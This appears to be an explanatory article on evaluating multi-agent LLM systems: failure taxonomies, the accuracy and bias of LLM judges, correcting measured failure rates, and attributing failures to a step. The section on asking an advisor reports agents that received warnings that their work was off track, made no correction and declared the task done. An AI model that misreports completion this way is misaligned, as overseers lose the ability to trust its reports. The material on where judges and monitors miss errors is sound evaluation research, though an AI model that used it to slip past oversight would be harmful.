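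The researchers began with six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, summarised each failed debate and suggested three to eight tags, with evidence for each. The researchers merged near-duplicates, sorted the tags into the categories, and used clustering software to find groups of tags that fitted none of them. This produced narrower labels such as *premature consensus*, in which agents settle on an answer without independently checking it, and *persistent wrong framing*, in which they keep a flawed interpretation of the question after someone has offered a correction.

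Recovery failures appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates and consensus failures in 83.4%. These are rates per run, unlike MAST's figures. The rates for the six categories add up to 333%, so the average failed debate had errors in more than three categories.

Three annotators tested the taxonomy by reading the same 200 failed debates. Before seeing the categories, they described in their own words what had gone wrong. Of the errors they described, 98.1% fitted one of the broad categories and 93.4% fitted a narrower label. This is good evidence that the taxonomy covers most of what a careful reader notices in such debates. It doesn't show whether the labels distinguish errors that need different remedies, because a vague label can fit many different errors.

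The annotators then labelled the debates using the taxonomy. Pitre and colleagues used the Jaccard score to measure agreement, which is the number of labels two people both used divided by the number that either used. Agreement was 0.82 for the broad categories and 0.73 for the narrower labels. These figures aren't comparable with MAST's kappa because the Jaccard score doesn't correct for chance. Two people who picked each of the six categories at random, as often as it occurs in the failed debates, would score about 0.5. A score of 0.82 is clearly better than that, but less impressive than it would be if chance agreement scored zero.

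Finding rare labels takes a large sample. A random sample of 50 of the study's failed debates was enough to find every broad category but only 81% of the narrowest labels. Finding 99% of those labels took 2,000 debates. Some rare labels matter a lot for coordination. Poor information sharing, for instance, appeared in 29 of the 3,211 debates. An assessor who reads 50 failed runs of a system with the same rate has about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one case.

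Pitre and colleagues tested whether several models could read a whole debate and assign the labels directly, which would save much of this work. The results were weak, especially for the narrower labels. The models could sometimes recognise a consensus or recovery failure, but they had trouble following a piece of evidence through the debate, tying an error to a particular turn, and judging whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake. The procedure that starts with summaries and tags did much better. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, was 0.91 against the agreed human labels for broad categories and 0.84 for narrower ones.

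### Why successful runs need labels too

An error that appears in most failed runs may be just as common in successful runs, so its frequency in failed runs alone is not enough to identify it as a cause of failure. Comparing the two rates requires a *contrast set*, a sample of successful runs labelled in the same way.

The contrast set in this study is the 500 successful debates mentioned earlier. Nearly all of them contained an error, and the average was 2.4. About half of all the debates failed, so imagine 1,000 failures and 1,000 successes with the error rates that Pitre and colleagues found:

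| Error | Failed debates with it | Successful debates with it | Chance of failure, given the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 350 | 350 | 50% |
| Coordination | 530 | 140 | 79% |
| Premature consensus | 710 | 200 | 78% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 600 | 80 | 88% |
| Communication | 184 | 346 | 35% |

A third of the failed debates contain a reasoning error, but debates with a reasoning error are no more likely to fail than any other. Someone who looked only at the failures, without comparing them with the successes, would miss this and might try to improve the agents' reasoning.

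The last row is a reason to be suspicious of the whole table, because taken literally it means that communication errors protect a debate from failing. The difference in labelling mentioned earlier is a more likely explanation. For successful debates, the model listed every error it could support with a quotation, including minor ones such as weak reasoning that nobody had challenged, while the procedure for failed debates focused on what had made them fail. The researchers therefore interpret only the large gaps.

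Some of the large gaps follow partly from how the failure types are defined. One type of recovery failure applies only when the agents fail to turn a disagreement into a correct final answer, so a debate that ends correctly cannot have it. Persistent wrong framing has a similar problem, because agents who keep a wrong interpretation to the end will rarely give the right answer.

The same study includes a better comparison, using data gathered for an early-warning monitor. The researchers took 152 pairs of debates, each with one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question, and had a model label both without access to the outcomes. The model found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split nearly evenly between correct and incorrect ones, so the earlier gap between 20% and 71% almost disappeared.

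Several things could explain the drop from 51 percentage points to almost nothing. Pairing removes the effect of hard questions, which can produce both hasty agreement and wrong answers. A different model assigned the labels, with stricter minimum conditions. The labels were also noisy, with a kappa of only 0.62 between two labelling runs. Noise shrinks real differences, but it is unlikely to account for a drop this large. Premature consensus is probably a much weaker sign of failure than the contrast set suggests.

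Even matched and blind labels would only show which errors are associated with failure. Finding the cause requires changing the system and running it again. Pitre and colleagues ran versions of their systems that differed in one respect on the same questions. On two sets of questions that require several pieces of evidence, letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Neither increasing the number of agents from three to seven nor giving them explicit roles made a significant difference. Errors in the use of tools and evidence had been about equally common in successes and failures, so it would have been hard to predict from the labels that access to evidence would matter this much.

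### Counting the chances to fail

Using a taxonomy to compare systems can be misleading. An agent can only ignore input that it receives, and some systems pass along far more of it than others. So if agents ignored one another in 2% of one system's failures and 60% of another's, the gap may reflect how much input the agents received rather than how well they used it.

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, give a good illustration, also from October 2026. In their system, a cheap model does the work and a stronger model can advise it at certain points, such as before the next instruction or before it hands in the result. They compared several ways of deciding when to ask for advice, including ARIA, a small program that learns from past runs when advice pays off. An LLM judge then gave every failed run with a usable trace one main failure mode from MAST. For a set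 of software repair tasks, with 150 runs per method, the results were:

| When the system asks for advice | Advice per run | Runs that failed | Failures mainly from ignored input | Such failures per 100 pieces of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the directing agent chooses to | 0.41 | 71% | 0% | 0 |
| At random | 2.5 | 72% | 16% | 5 |
| By fixed rules | 2.75 | 59% | 47% | 10 |
| When ARIA decides | 2.8 | 52% | 58% | 11 |
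| At every opportunity, up to ten times | about 5.5 | 45% | 71% | 6 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other three. Per piece of advice, the system that always asks does better than ARIA and about as well as random timing. It also fails least often. But ignored input accounts for 71% of its failures, by far the highest share, which makes it look the worst at using advice. The share is so high partly because advice prevents other kinds of failure, and partly because there is twice as much advice to ignore.

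The directing agent's score of zero is no achievement either. It asked for advice less than once every two runs, and usually late.

The last column has its own weaknesses. It counts a failed run once, however much advice the agent ignored, and the judge reviewed only failed runs. Agents may also have ignored advice in successful runs, perhaps rightly. But a human check of 40 runs supports the basic finding, matching the judge's main label in 35 of them. Whenever an advisor's final piece of advice warned that the work was off track, the working agent received the warning, made no correction and declared the task done.

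Sowietzki and colleagues also compare their overall figure for ignored input, 17.3%, with MAST's 1.9%. The two figures probably differ in their denominators as well as in the amount of communication involved. MAST's figure is a share of all labels, and a run can have several, while theirs seems to be a share of failed runs, each with one main label.

Failure modes can be compared more fairly by dividing the count of each mode by the number of chances the agents had to commit it. For ignored input, that is the number of relevant messages an agent received, which an assessor can count from a good trace. For bad decisions by a moderator, it is the number of debates that had a moderator. For withheld information, it is the number of times an agent had information another agent needed. No log lists those occasions, so someone has to decide what each agent needed, and two assessors could count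 different numbers of chances in the same trace.

A company also needs the failure rate per run, because that determines how often it loses money. If the retailer replaced its three agents with one, no agent could withhold a delivery date from another, so the rate of such failures would fall to zero. But the single agent could still order too many consoles and set the price too high.

### A taxonomy for each system

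MAST's modes are general enough to fit many systems, which makes them vague about any particular one. "Withholding information" would fit the shop, but "setting a price without checking pending deliveries" would give the retailer a clearer idea of what to change. In July 2026, MAST's lead author and a partly new team published AdaMAST, a method for producing such specific labels automatically (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026, *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*).

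AdaMAST builds a list of failure modes from a collection of one system's traces. A language model identifies the subject area and the agents' roles, then proposes failure modes of three kinds: faults in the surrounding system, faults of a particular role, and mistakes specific to the subject. AdaMAST then merges duplicates and removes modes that no trace supports, which typically leaves about 20. One mode for a system that solves competition programming problems is choosing the wrong family of algorithm, and one for a simulated marketplace is misusing a strong bargaining position.

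Before anyone uses the list, four language models apply it to five held-out traces. The list passes if their average kappa reaches 0.75 for the broad kinds of failure and the list covers enough of the errors. Otherwise the software edits the list and tries again, for up to five rounds in all. The paper points out that this test establishes consistency but not correctness, since four models can agree on a label that a human expert would reject.

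The test of correctness used 117 traces that four software engineers had already labelled with a hand-made list of 20 categories. A panel of models labelled the traces with that list and with AdaMAST's, using the same prompts. The panel's agreement with the engineers (kappa) was 0.52 with the hand-made list and 0.68 with AdaMAST's. This is surprising because the engineers had used the hand-made list themselves. But the comparison covers only broad areas of failure and requires a mapping between the two lists, so it doesn't show that the specific labels are right.

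AdaMAST's practical advantage over MAST is small so far. In one test, a coding agent stopped at set points to check its own work for failures. It solved 60% of tasks when it wrote free-form criticism, 68% when it checked against MAST and 70% when it checked against its own AdaMAST list. The test had 50 tasks, so the difference between MAST and AdaMAST is one task. A larger test, with 655 maths olympiad problems, used the failure labels to guide an automatic redesign of the system. The redesigned systems scored 87.9% with free-form criticism, 89.5% with MAST and 91.9% with AdaMAST, in one run of each. In both tests, much of the improvement over free-form criticism came from having named failure modes at all.

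The failure modes on AdaMAST's lists also appear in successful runs. On 17 tasks that an agent solved only some of the time, the median failed attempt had four of the listed failure modes and the median successful one had three. Picking the attempt with the fewest failure modes would give a success rate of 67%, compared with 58% for picking at random.

Researchers cannot add up or compare results from different tailored lists. Across six subject areas, pairs of AdaMAST lists shared an average of 14% of their failure modes. When Cemri and colleagues reduced the lists to a fixed set of general failures, such as endless loops and wrong output formats, the overlap rose to 50%. It is hard to tell how much of the difference reflects the systems themselves without comparing two lists made separately from the same system. If those also shared few modes, part of the low overlap would come from the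 list-making process and chance differences in wording.

Failure counts can become hard to compare within a single system too. AdaMAST can revise its list of failure modes as the system changes, and in the olympiad test the list shrank from 36 modes to 16. If a developer counted failures with the old list in March and the new one in June, the count could fall only because there were fewer modes to mark.

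A team with its own list of failure modes can assign each one to a mode in MAST, then use its own specific modes for repairs and report MAST's general ones to outsiders. When the list changes, the team can relabel a sample of old traces with the new version. An insurer comparing twenty retailers would then have the same fourteen categories for all of them, but it would still need to know how many runs each retailer had labelled, whether those runs included successes, and how much the agents communicated.

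## Labelling traces with a language model

Reading traces by hand is slow. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three experienced data scientists took 20 to 30 minutes per trace just to check errors that a model had already flagged. An *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to read a trace and label it, is far cheaper. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), three judges labelled 1,832 short agent messages for $2.71 in total. MAST's percentages also came from a judge, so interpreting them requires knowing how often that judge was wrong.

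### From definitions to labels

The assessor first writes a definition of each failure mode. One for the shop might be "the pricing agent changes a price without looking up pending deliveries". A few labelled examples help, especially near misses, such as a run where the agent looked up the deliveries and then ignored them. The software sends the judge model the definitions, the examples and a trace, and asks for a yes or no on each mode, with a quotation from the trace to support each yes.

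People then label some of the same traces, and the assessor compares their answers with the judge's. The labellers should not see the judge's answers first. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this makes people more likely to agree with it.

Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 as their judge and compared it with human experts, with and without examples in the prompt:

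| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 without examples | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| o1 with examples | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all yes-or-no decisions on which the judge matches the experts. *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of the experts' yeses that the judge finds. *Precision* is the share of the judge's yeses that the experts agree with. *Specificity* is the share of the experts' noes that the judge also marks no. The table doesn't include specificity, but it can be calculated from the other figures.

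Let $\pi$ be the share of decisions on which the experts said yes. The judge with examples missed $0.23\pi$ and found $0.77\pi$. Since 83.3% of its yeses were right, it also gave about $0.154\pi$ false ones. All its errors together make up 6% of decisions, so $0.384\pi = 0.06$ and $\pi$ is about 16%. For every 1,000 decisions, that means:

| | Judge: yes | Judge: no |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: yes | 120 | 36 |
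| Experts: no | 24 | 820 |

The specificity is therefore about 0.971, and the false-positive rate is about 2.9%. The same calculation gives a false-positive rate of 5.7% without examples, so the examples halved the rate.

These figures are based on little data. The experts labelled 21 traces in their agreement rounds, which gives at most 294 decisions and about seven false positives. Even if all the decisions were independent, the actual false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 5.7%.

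This judge has no published accuracy figure for new systems. The kappa of 0.79 on two systems not used to build MAST almost certainly measures agreement between people, so it doesn't show that o1 can label traces from new systems.

Sowietzki and colleagues cite the 94% accuracy as a reference point for their own judge, which matched the main failure mode chosen by a human in 87.5% of runs. The two figures measure different things. A judge that answered no to every question would score 84% on the MAST measure and zero on theirs, so 87.5% may well be the better result.

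### Why a rare failure needs its own check

Suppose a failure mode occurs in 2% of runs, and the judge is as accurate on it as it is overall. Of 1,000 runs, 20 contain the failure, and the judge flags about 15 of them. It also wrongly flags about 28 of the other 980 runs (2.9%). The assessor would report a rate of 4.3%, more than twice the true rate, and a little over a third of the flags would be correct.

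MAST's own data suggest that the judge's accuracy probably differs from mode to mode. In the table above, the judge flags a failure in 144 of 1,000 decisions, or about two per run. If it also averages two per run across the full collection, it flagged withheld information, which accounts for 0.85% of its labels, in 1.7% of runs. A false-positive rate of 2.9% would have produced more flags than that even if no agent had withheld anything. The judge may flag this mode less readily, in which case it may also miss more real cases.

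Pooled accuracy hardly reflects such differences. A judge that never reported a failure occurring in 2% of runs would still be right about that mode 98% of the time, and its accuracy across all fourteen modes would fall by only 0.14 percentage points. A sample of 21 traces would most likely contain no case of the failure, leaving no way to calculate the judge's recall for it.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) compared an LLM judge's verdicts with a person's on the behaviour of simulated users in 100 runs. The person passed 90 of the runs. The judge's verdict matched the person's in 77 runs, whereas passing every run would have matched the person's in 90. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.14.

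### Correcting the rate

Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and researchers now apply their solution, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to LLM judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it as follows. Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $q_1$ the judge's recall and $q_0$ its specificity. The share of runs that the judge flags is

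$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

where the first term counts correct flags and the second counts false ones. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, $p = 0.0434$, $q_1 = 0.77$ and $q_0 = 0.9714$, and the formula returns the true 2%. If the specificity were 0.96 instead, the same flags would give

$$\theta = \frac{0.0434 + 0.96 - 1}{0.77 + 0.96 - 1} = 0.005$$

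or 0.5%. A difference of about one percentage point in specificity removes three quarters of the estimated failures. To measure specificity to within a point or so, people would have to label about 900 traces that don't contain the failure. Running the agents more often would make $p$ more precise but would do nothing for $q_0$.

The correction can give a negative rate if the judge flags fewer runs than its estimated false-positive rate predicts. In the study of LLM recommenders, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. It also calculates intervals that include the uncertainty in the judge's recall and specificity. Any report of a corrected rate should include such intervals. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*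 (2025) gives a formula for the interval and a way to divide the labelling effort between cases with and without the failure.

Measured failure rates are harder to correct when the judge misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined agents in commercial use whose judge had a recall of about 0.2. It roughly calculates that a flag rate of 10% could mean a true failure rate between 29% and 56%. In one part of the study, the judge flagged nothing, so no formula could recover the true rate from its output.

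High recall can be misleading too. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted errors in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four kinds of error left the final reply unchanged. A judge given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with these errors, but it flagged the correct runs just as often. It couldn't have detected the errors, because its input was the same with or without them. When the same model had to check every step, it flagged all the runs with these errors and none of 100 correct ones.

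### When the system or the judge changes

An assessor might measure a judge's recall and specificity once and use them for years. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this assumes the judge has the same error rates on every system. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that this assumption can fail because a judge's error rates may depend on the traces it reads.

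Suppose one in five runs of the shop contains a certain failure, and the judge finds 77% of these cases. With a false-positive rate of 2.9%, it flags 17.7% of runs. The developers then redesign the agents, which makes the traces much longer. The failure is still as common as before, but the judge now finds only half the cases, so it flags 12.3% of runs. The developers would see the share of flagged runs fall by nearly a third and might well credit their redesign.

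Replacing the judge's model can have a similar effect. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested six judging methods with five models on 931 runs of agents operating phone apps. The accuracy of a single method varied by 5.6 to 10.5 percentage points depending on the model. Of two models whose errors they examined closely, one tended to reject successful runs and the other to accept failed ones. A company that upgrades its judge's model could therefore measure a different success rate even if its agents haven't changed.

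The remedy is to have people label a new random sample whenever the agents or the judge changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* also recommends reporting a range instead of a corrected rate when existing human labels don't cover the new system. Its protocol has not been tried with live judges yet.

### How instructions change the labels

Some assessors want one main label for each failed run, so they need a way to choose when several failure modes fit. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, measured how much that choice matters. The study covers single models solving school maths problems, but assessors of agents could easily use the same procedure.

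Twelve models answered the problems in up to eleven languages. A judge, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for evidence of each type of failure separately. In "compositional collapse", a model identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. In "reasoning drift", a solution begins correctly and a later error invalidates the rest. Half of the 1,546 failures showed evidence of more than one type, nearly always these two. The software checked the types in a fixed order and kept the first match. With the same evidence, collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures, depending on that order.

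Several of MAST's modes fit the shop's failure, so it presents the same choice. A judge told to choose the "main" failure must also give one mode priority, but has no written rule for doing so. MAST's judge avoids this choice by marking every mode that applies. However, Cemri and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.63 between modes with similar symptoms and warn that a judge may confuse them.

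Beesetty also had native speakers review 179 of the answers. They agreed almost perfectly with the judge on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.932), but hardly more than chance on whether a wrong answer showed collapse (kappa 0.093). A second group of native speakers agreed with the first on collapse at a kappa of 0.659 for the 121 answers that both groups could label clearly, so the category was not too vague for people to apply fairly consistently.

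The judge's instructions differed from the human labellers' in four ways. Its definition included parts of the problem that a model had invented, as well as parts the model had noticed. The judge had to search for evidence of every failure type, while people answered one yes-or-no question. It had no example, and it had to judge against the reference answer. When Beesetty gave the judge the humans' instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 answers that it could also label clearly. That is close to the agreement between the two groups, though the experiment doesn't show which of the four differences mattered most.

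Some of the remaining disagreement came from translation errors in the test. The Bengali and Chinese versions of two problems didn't mention that certain puppies had spots, so models that solved the problems as written got answers that didn't match the key. The judge labelled 27 of 32 such answers as collapse, while the two groups of people labelled 4 and 8. Similarly, a tool that returns bad data could make a sound agent look careless.

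### Reporting an error is not making one

When agents discuss one another's mistakes, a language-model judge can count the discussion as more mistakes. Rodrigues discovered this after publishing the opposite conclusion. In the experiment, three agents plan a trip, and the booking agent's instructions name the wrong city. The original judge flagged any statement that contradicted the true facts. When all the agents could read one another's messages, the share of facts flagged rose from 28.9% to 55.4%, which made it look as if the error had spread through the group.

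But suppose the planning agent writes that the booking record lists Lisbon and the task says Barcelona. It has caught the error, and the judge flags it for mentioning Lisbon. Rodrigues therefore had three other models label the saved messages again, separating wrong claims that an agent makes from wrong claims that it only reports. The judge's original measure adds the two together:

$$H_M = H_A + H_T$$

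$H_A$ is the rate at which agents assert wrong claims, $H_T$ is the rate at which they attribute wrong claims to someone else, and $H_M$ is the rate at which wrong claims appear at all. Sharing messages raised $H_T$ by 22 percentage points and changed $H_A$ by −2.1 points (95% interval −4.6 to +0.4). The new judges found no messages that asserted the wrong city among 50 from the other two agents.

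The original measure would have penalised a system for catching its own errors, and more so the more its agents communicated. More runs would not have fixed this, because the judge was labelling the wrong thing. The new result includes only ten trials with full sharing, and no person has checked the labels yet. In later trials with two Claude judges, asserted errors rose by 1.6 points when an error counted if either judge flagged it, and fell by 5 points when both had to flag it.

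### Long traces and uncertain human labels

The largest recent test on multi-agent traces leaves much doubt about what LLM judges miss. For *MASIF* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 1,828 traces, more than half of them from MAST's collection. Two people then checked 45 traces and found 21 failures the model had not labelled, spread across 11 traces. Only five of the 21 were found by both people.

Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. If the two people worked independently and found similar numbers of failures, the same method gives an estimate of about 34 failures that the judge missed, including 13 that neither person found. But some of the 16 failures that only one person found may not be failures, so the true number of misses could be higher or lower than the 21 the two people found.

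Tests on single agents suggest that trace length is part of the difficulty. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that on the longest quarter of traces, judges' accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points on individual steps and by 11 to 22 points in finding the first error. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a similar decline in finding the critical error, on data that include Who&When. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges agreed well with people on three narrower checks of coding agents but struggled to tell whether an agent had followed its instructions from start to finish. Detecting many coordination failures requires similar tracking across a trace. To notice that the ordering agent withheld the delivery date, a judge has to connect what one agent knew with what another did later.

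People also find it difficult to label traces. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 536 failed multi-agent runs, and a fourth examined the trace and settled the final label. An annotator's label had to match the final one on the failure types, the main type and the location. By this strict test, all three annotators matched the final label in only 35% of runs, and none did in 19%.

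A judge's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on whose labels count as correct. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a judge matched one annotator on 91.5% of decisions and the other on 84.5%, while the annotators matched each other on 86.8%. Combining the labels of several annotators helps. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts labelling invented facts in long transcripts agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.398, but the judge agreed with their majority vote at 0.707. The paper attributes this to the vote evening out individual differences in strictness, which seems plausible.

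### Judges that share a model with the agents

Using the same model for the judge and the agents may be convenient, but one risk is that the judge favours its own family of models. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested four judges on agents that handle customer complaints, and each judge favoured agents from its own family most. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), in its review of earlier work, notes that simple comparisons can mix favouritism with real quality. For example, a Claude judge may rate Claude agents highly because they did well.

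*GAUGE* (2026) separates favouritism from real differences in quality by comparing judges. If Claude agents are simply better, a judge from another company should also rate them higher. A Claude judge scored Claude agents higher than a GPT judge did, and this gap was 0.75 points larger than the gap for other agents, on a seven-point scale. But the two judges ranked the agents in almost the same order, so favouritism may matter less for choosing between agents than for deciding whether one is good enough.

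Favouritism may also be weaker when the judge has to identify specific errors. Pisupati and colleagues found no significant sign of it in judges that flagged individual steps. Their counts allow a comparison like the one in *GAUGE*. On customer-service tasks, a Qwen judge flagged 1.34 times as many steps by a GPT agent as by a Qwen agent. A GPT judge that favoured its own family would have a lower ratio. The GPT judge's ratio was lower when it reasoned briefly (1.06) but not when it reasoned at length (1.39).

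A judge may also share an agent's blind spots, and this problem could be harder to detect. If the forecasting agent reads 10.5K on a chart as 105K, a judge running on the same model may misread the chart the same way and find no error. A second judge from the same model family may miss the error too.

Agreement between two model judges is weak evidence that either is right. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, report that two models labelling the same multi-agent traces agreed with a kappa of 0.82, but this doesn't show that people would agree with them. In Beesetty's study, a DeepSeek judge agreed with the original Claude judge at 0.333 and with the two groups of people at no more than 0.09. Choosing a judge from another company is sensible, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, so human labels are still necessary.

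### Before reporting a rate

Some failures don't need a judge. A short program can search the shop's traces for price changes with no earlier delivery lookup. A judge is more useful for a question such as "did the forecast mislead the ordering agent?" Suppose the retailer has 1,000 test runs and the judge has flagged 43 of them for this. Several checks should come before anyone reports 4.3%:

1. Have two people label the same sample, using the judge's exact instructions. If they disagree with each other, the definition probably needs work. If they agree with each other but not with the judge, the problem is more likely to be the judge or its prompt.
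2. Include difficult cases in that sample. Beesetty's early results covered six languages and showed almost no difference between the judge's and the humans' rates of collapse, because the languages on which the models did best had come back first.
3. Have people read all 43 flagged runs and a random sample of the rest. If 15 of the flags are right and one of 300 unflagged runs contains the failure, about three of the 957 unflagged runs probably do. The estimate is then 18 runs, or 1.8%, with a 95% range of roughly 1.5% to 3.3%. This avoids borrowing a specificity from other failure modes or another system.
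4. Read the judge's reasons as well as its labels. People checked 430 errors flagged by the GPT judge that reasoned at length in Pisupati and colleagues' study. They fully accepted 58%, rejected 16%, and found that the other 26% identified the right step for the wrong reason. Repairs based on those reasons could easily miss the problem.
5. If each run gets only one label, repeat the count with a different order of priority, and report how many runs fit more than one label.
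6. Save the judge's model version and full prompt with the results. Publish the number of runs, flags and human labels alongside the rate, so that others can work out how uncertain it is.

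## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

A failure mode describes how a run failed, but a developer also needs to know where to look to fix the system. *Failure attribution* means identifying the agent and the step that caused a failed run. Most research on it assumes that each failure has one such step. This assumption works well for a misread chart, but less well for the shop, where two reasonable decisions conflicted.

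### What makes a step decisive

Most later work uses the definition of the decisive step from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a run as a sequence of states and actions, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$, in which exactly one agent acts at each step. $Z(\tau)$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds.

Suppose agent $i$ makes a mistake at step $t$. Replace its action with a correct one and call the resulting run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if this turns failure into success:

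$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = Z(\tau)\,\bigl(1 - Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\bigr)$$

The product is 1 for a decisive mistake and 0 for any other.

If several mistakes qualify, the definition picks the earliest:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t):\, \Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1} t$$

This definition is counterfactual because it depends on a run that never happened. If the forecasting agent reads 10.5K on a chart as 105K and the ordering agent buys ten times too much, the misreading is decisive as long as the right figure would have led to a sensible order.

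Whether correcting a step saves a failed run depends on what happens after that step. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this repairs every later mistake too, so correcting the first mistake would always save the run, even if that mistake was harmless. It makes more sense to let the agents continue as they normally would, but then they may make a new mistake or succeed by luck.

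The correction also has to be one the agent could have made with the information it had. Otherwise, an assessor could replace the first message of any run with the final answer, and the first step would count as decisive in every failure.

### How people labelled Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the collection of 184 failed runs, to test whether language models can find decisive steps. The runs are less varied than their total of 127 systems suggests, because 126 of those systems are teams assembled by a single program, CaptainAgent, which created a new team for each question. Each team contributed one run, and the other 58 runs come from Magentic-One. CaptainAgent's logs have at most ten steps, while Magentic-One's have between 5 and 130.

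Three experts each took a third of the logs. For each log, they named one agent and one step, explained the mistake, and noted whether they had any doubt. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, depending on the person. All three then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, and checked one another's remaining labels. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log.

The experts read each log and judged which correction would have made the run succeed, without rerunning anything. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts looked for the most severe one, which isn't always the earliest.

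For some logs, it is especially hard to judge whether correcting an agent's mistake would have prevented the failure. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the Magentic-One runs crashed when a content filter stopped the directing agent. A correction would have prevented such a crash only if the corrected run also got past the filter, and nobody can tell that from the log.

### Three prompts compared with guessing

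Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of asking a model which agent and which step caused a failure. In the whole-log method, the model reads the full log and names both. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake. In binary search, it chooses the half of the log that contains the mistake, then repeats this within the chosen half until one step is left.

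These are the results with GPT-4o, averaged over tests with and without the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

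The paper's best-known results are 53.5% accuracy for the agent, from the whole-log method, and 14.2% for the step, from the step-by-step method. Each was the highest score among the methods for that task. Both figures give equal weight to the results on short and long logs. Random guessing, averaged the same way, scores 20.6% for the agent and 11.6% for the step.

The chance figure for short logs, which makes the 14.2% look barely better than chance, may be too high. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the average length of these logs as 8.7 steps. Picking one step at random should then succeed about 12% of the time, unless quite a few logs are very short. The step-by-step method's 20.4% is a real but modest improvement on 12%.

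Random guessing is too low a baseline for judging how well a method identifies the agent that caused a failure. In the Magentic-One runs, the experts blamed the web-browsing agent most often, so always naming that agent would be more accurate than choosing among the agents with equal probability. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) omits agent accuracy for this reason.

The step-by-step method is weak on long logs because it stops at the first step it flags as an error. In the Magentic-One runs, the decisive step comes sixteenth on average. A model that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps would reach the sixteenth step in 46% of runs. On the longest logs (93 or more steps), all three methods almost never found the exact step.

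The methods can be combined by using the whole-log method to identify the agent and then the step-by-step method to search only that agent's steps. This raised accuracy on long logs somewhat, to 12.3%, but used nearly nine times as many tokens as the whole-log method alone.

An approximate answer can still save time for someone reading the log. On the long logs, the whole-log method picked a step within five steps of the experts' choice in 43% of runs. All three methods also agreed with the experts on which agent was most often to blame across the Magentic-One runs. They may therefore be more useful for deciding which agent to work on than for explaining a single failure.

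### What newer methods add

The 14.2% figure is out of date. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted five commercial models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on about half of Who&When. The models found the exact step in 43% to 52% of the short logs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. The test included only 28 long logs, so the long-log range represents 7 to 11 correct answers. The labels have been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training.

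Other researchers have built dedicated tools. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into data-driven, constraint-guided and causal-inference approaches, though many tools combine them.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe AgenTracer and StepFinder as models trained to attribute failures, using runs with labelled or artificially inserted errors. Inserted errors are easy to label because the developer knows where each one is, but they may not resemble the mistakes agents make on their own. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues retrained StepFinder with a different underlying model, Qwen3.5-9B, it found the decisive step in only 16% of short Who&When logs and 13% of long ones.

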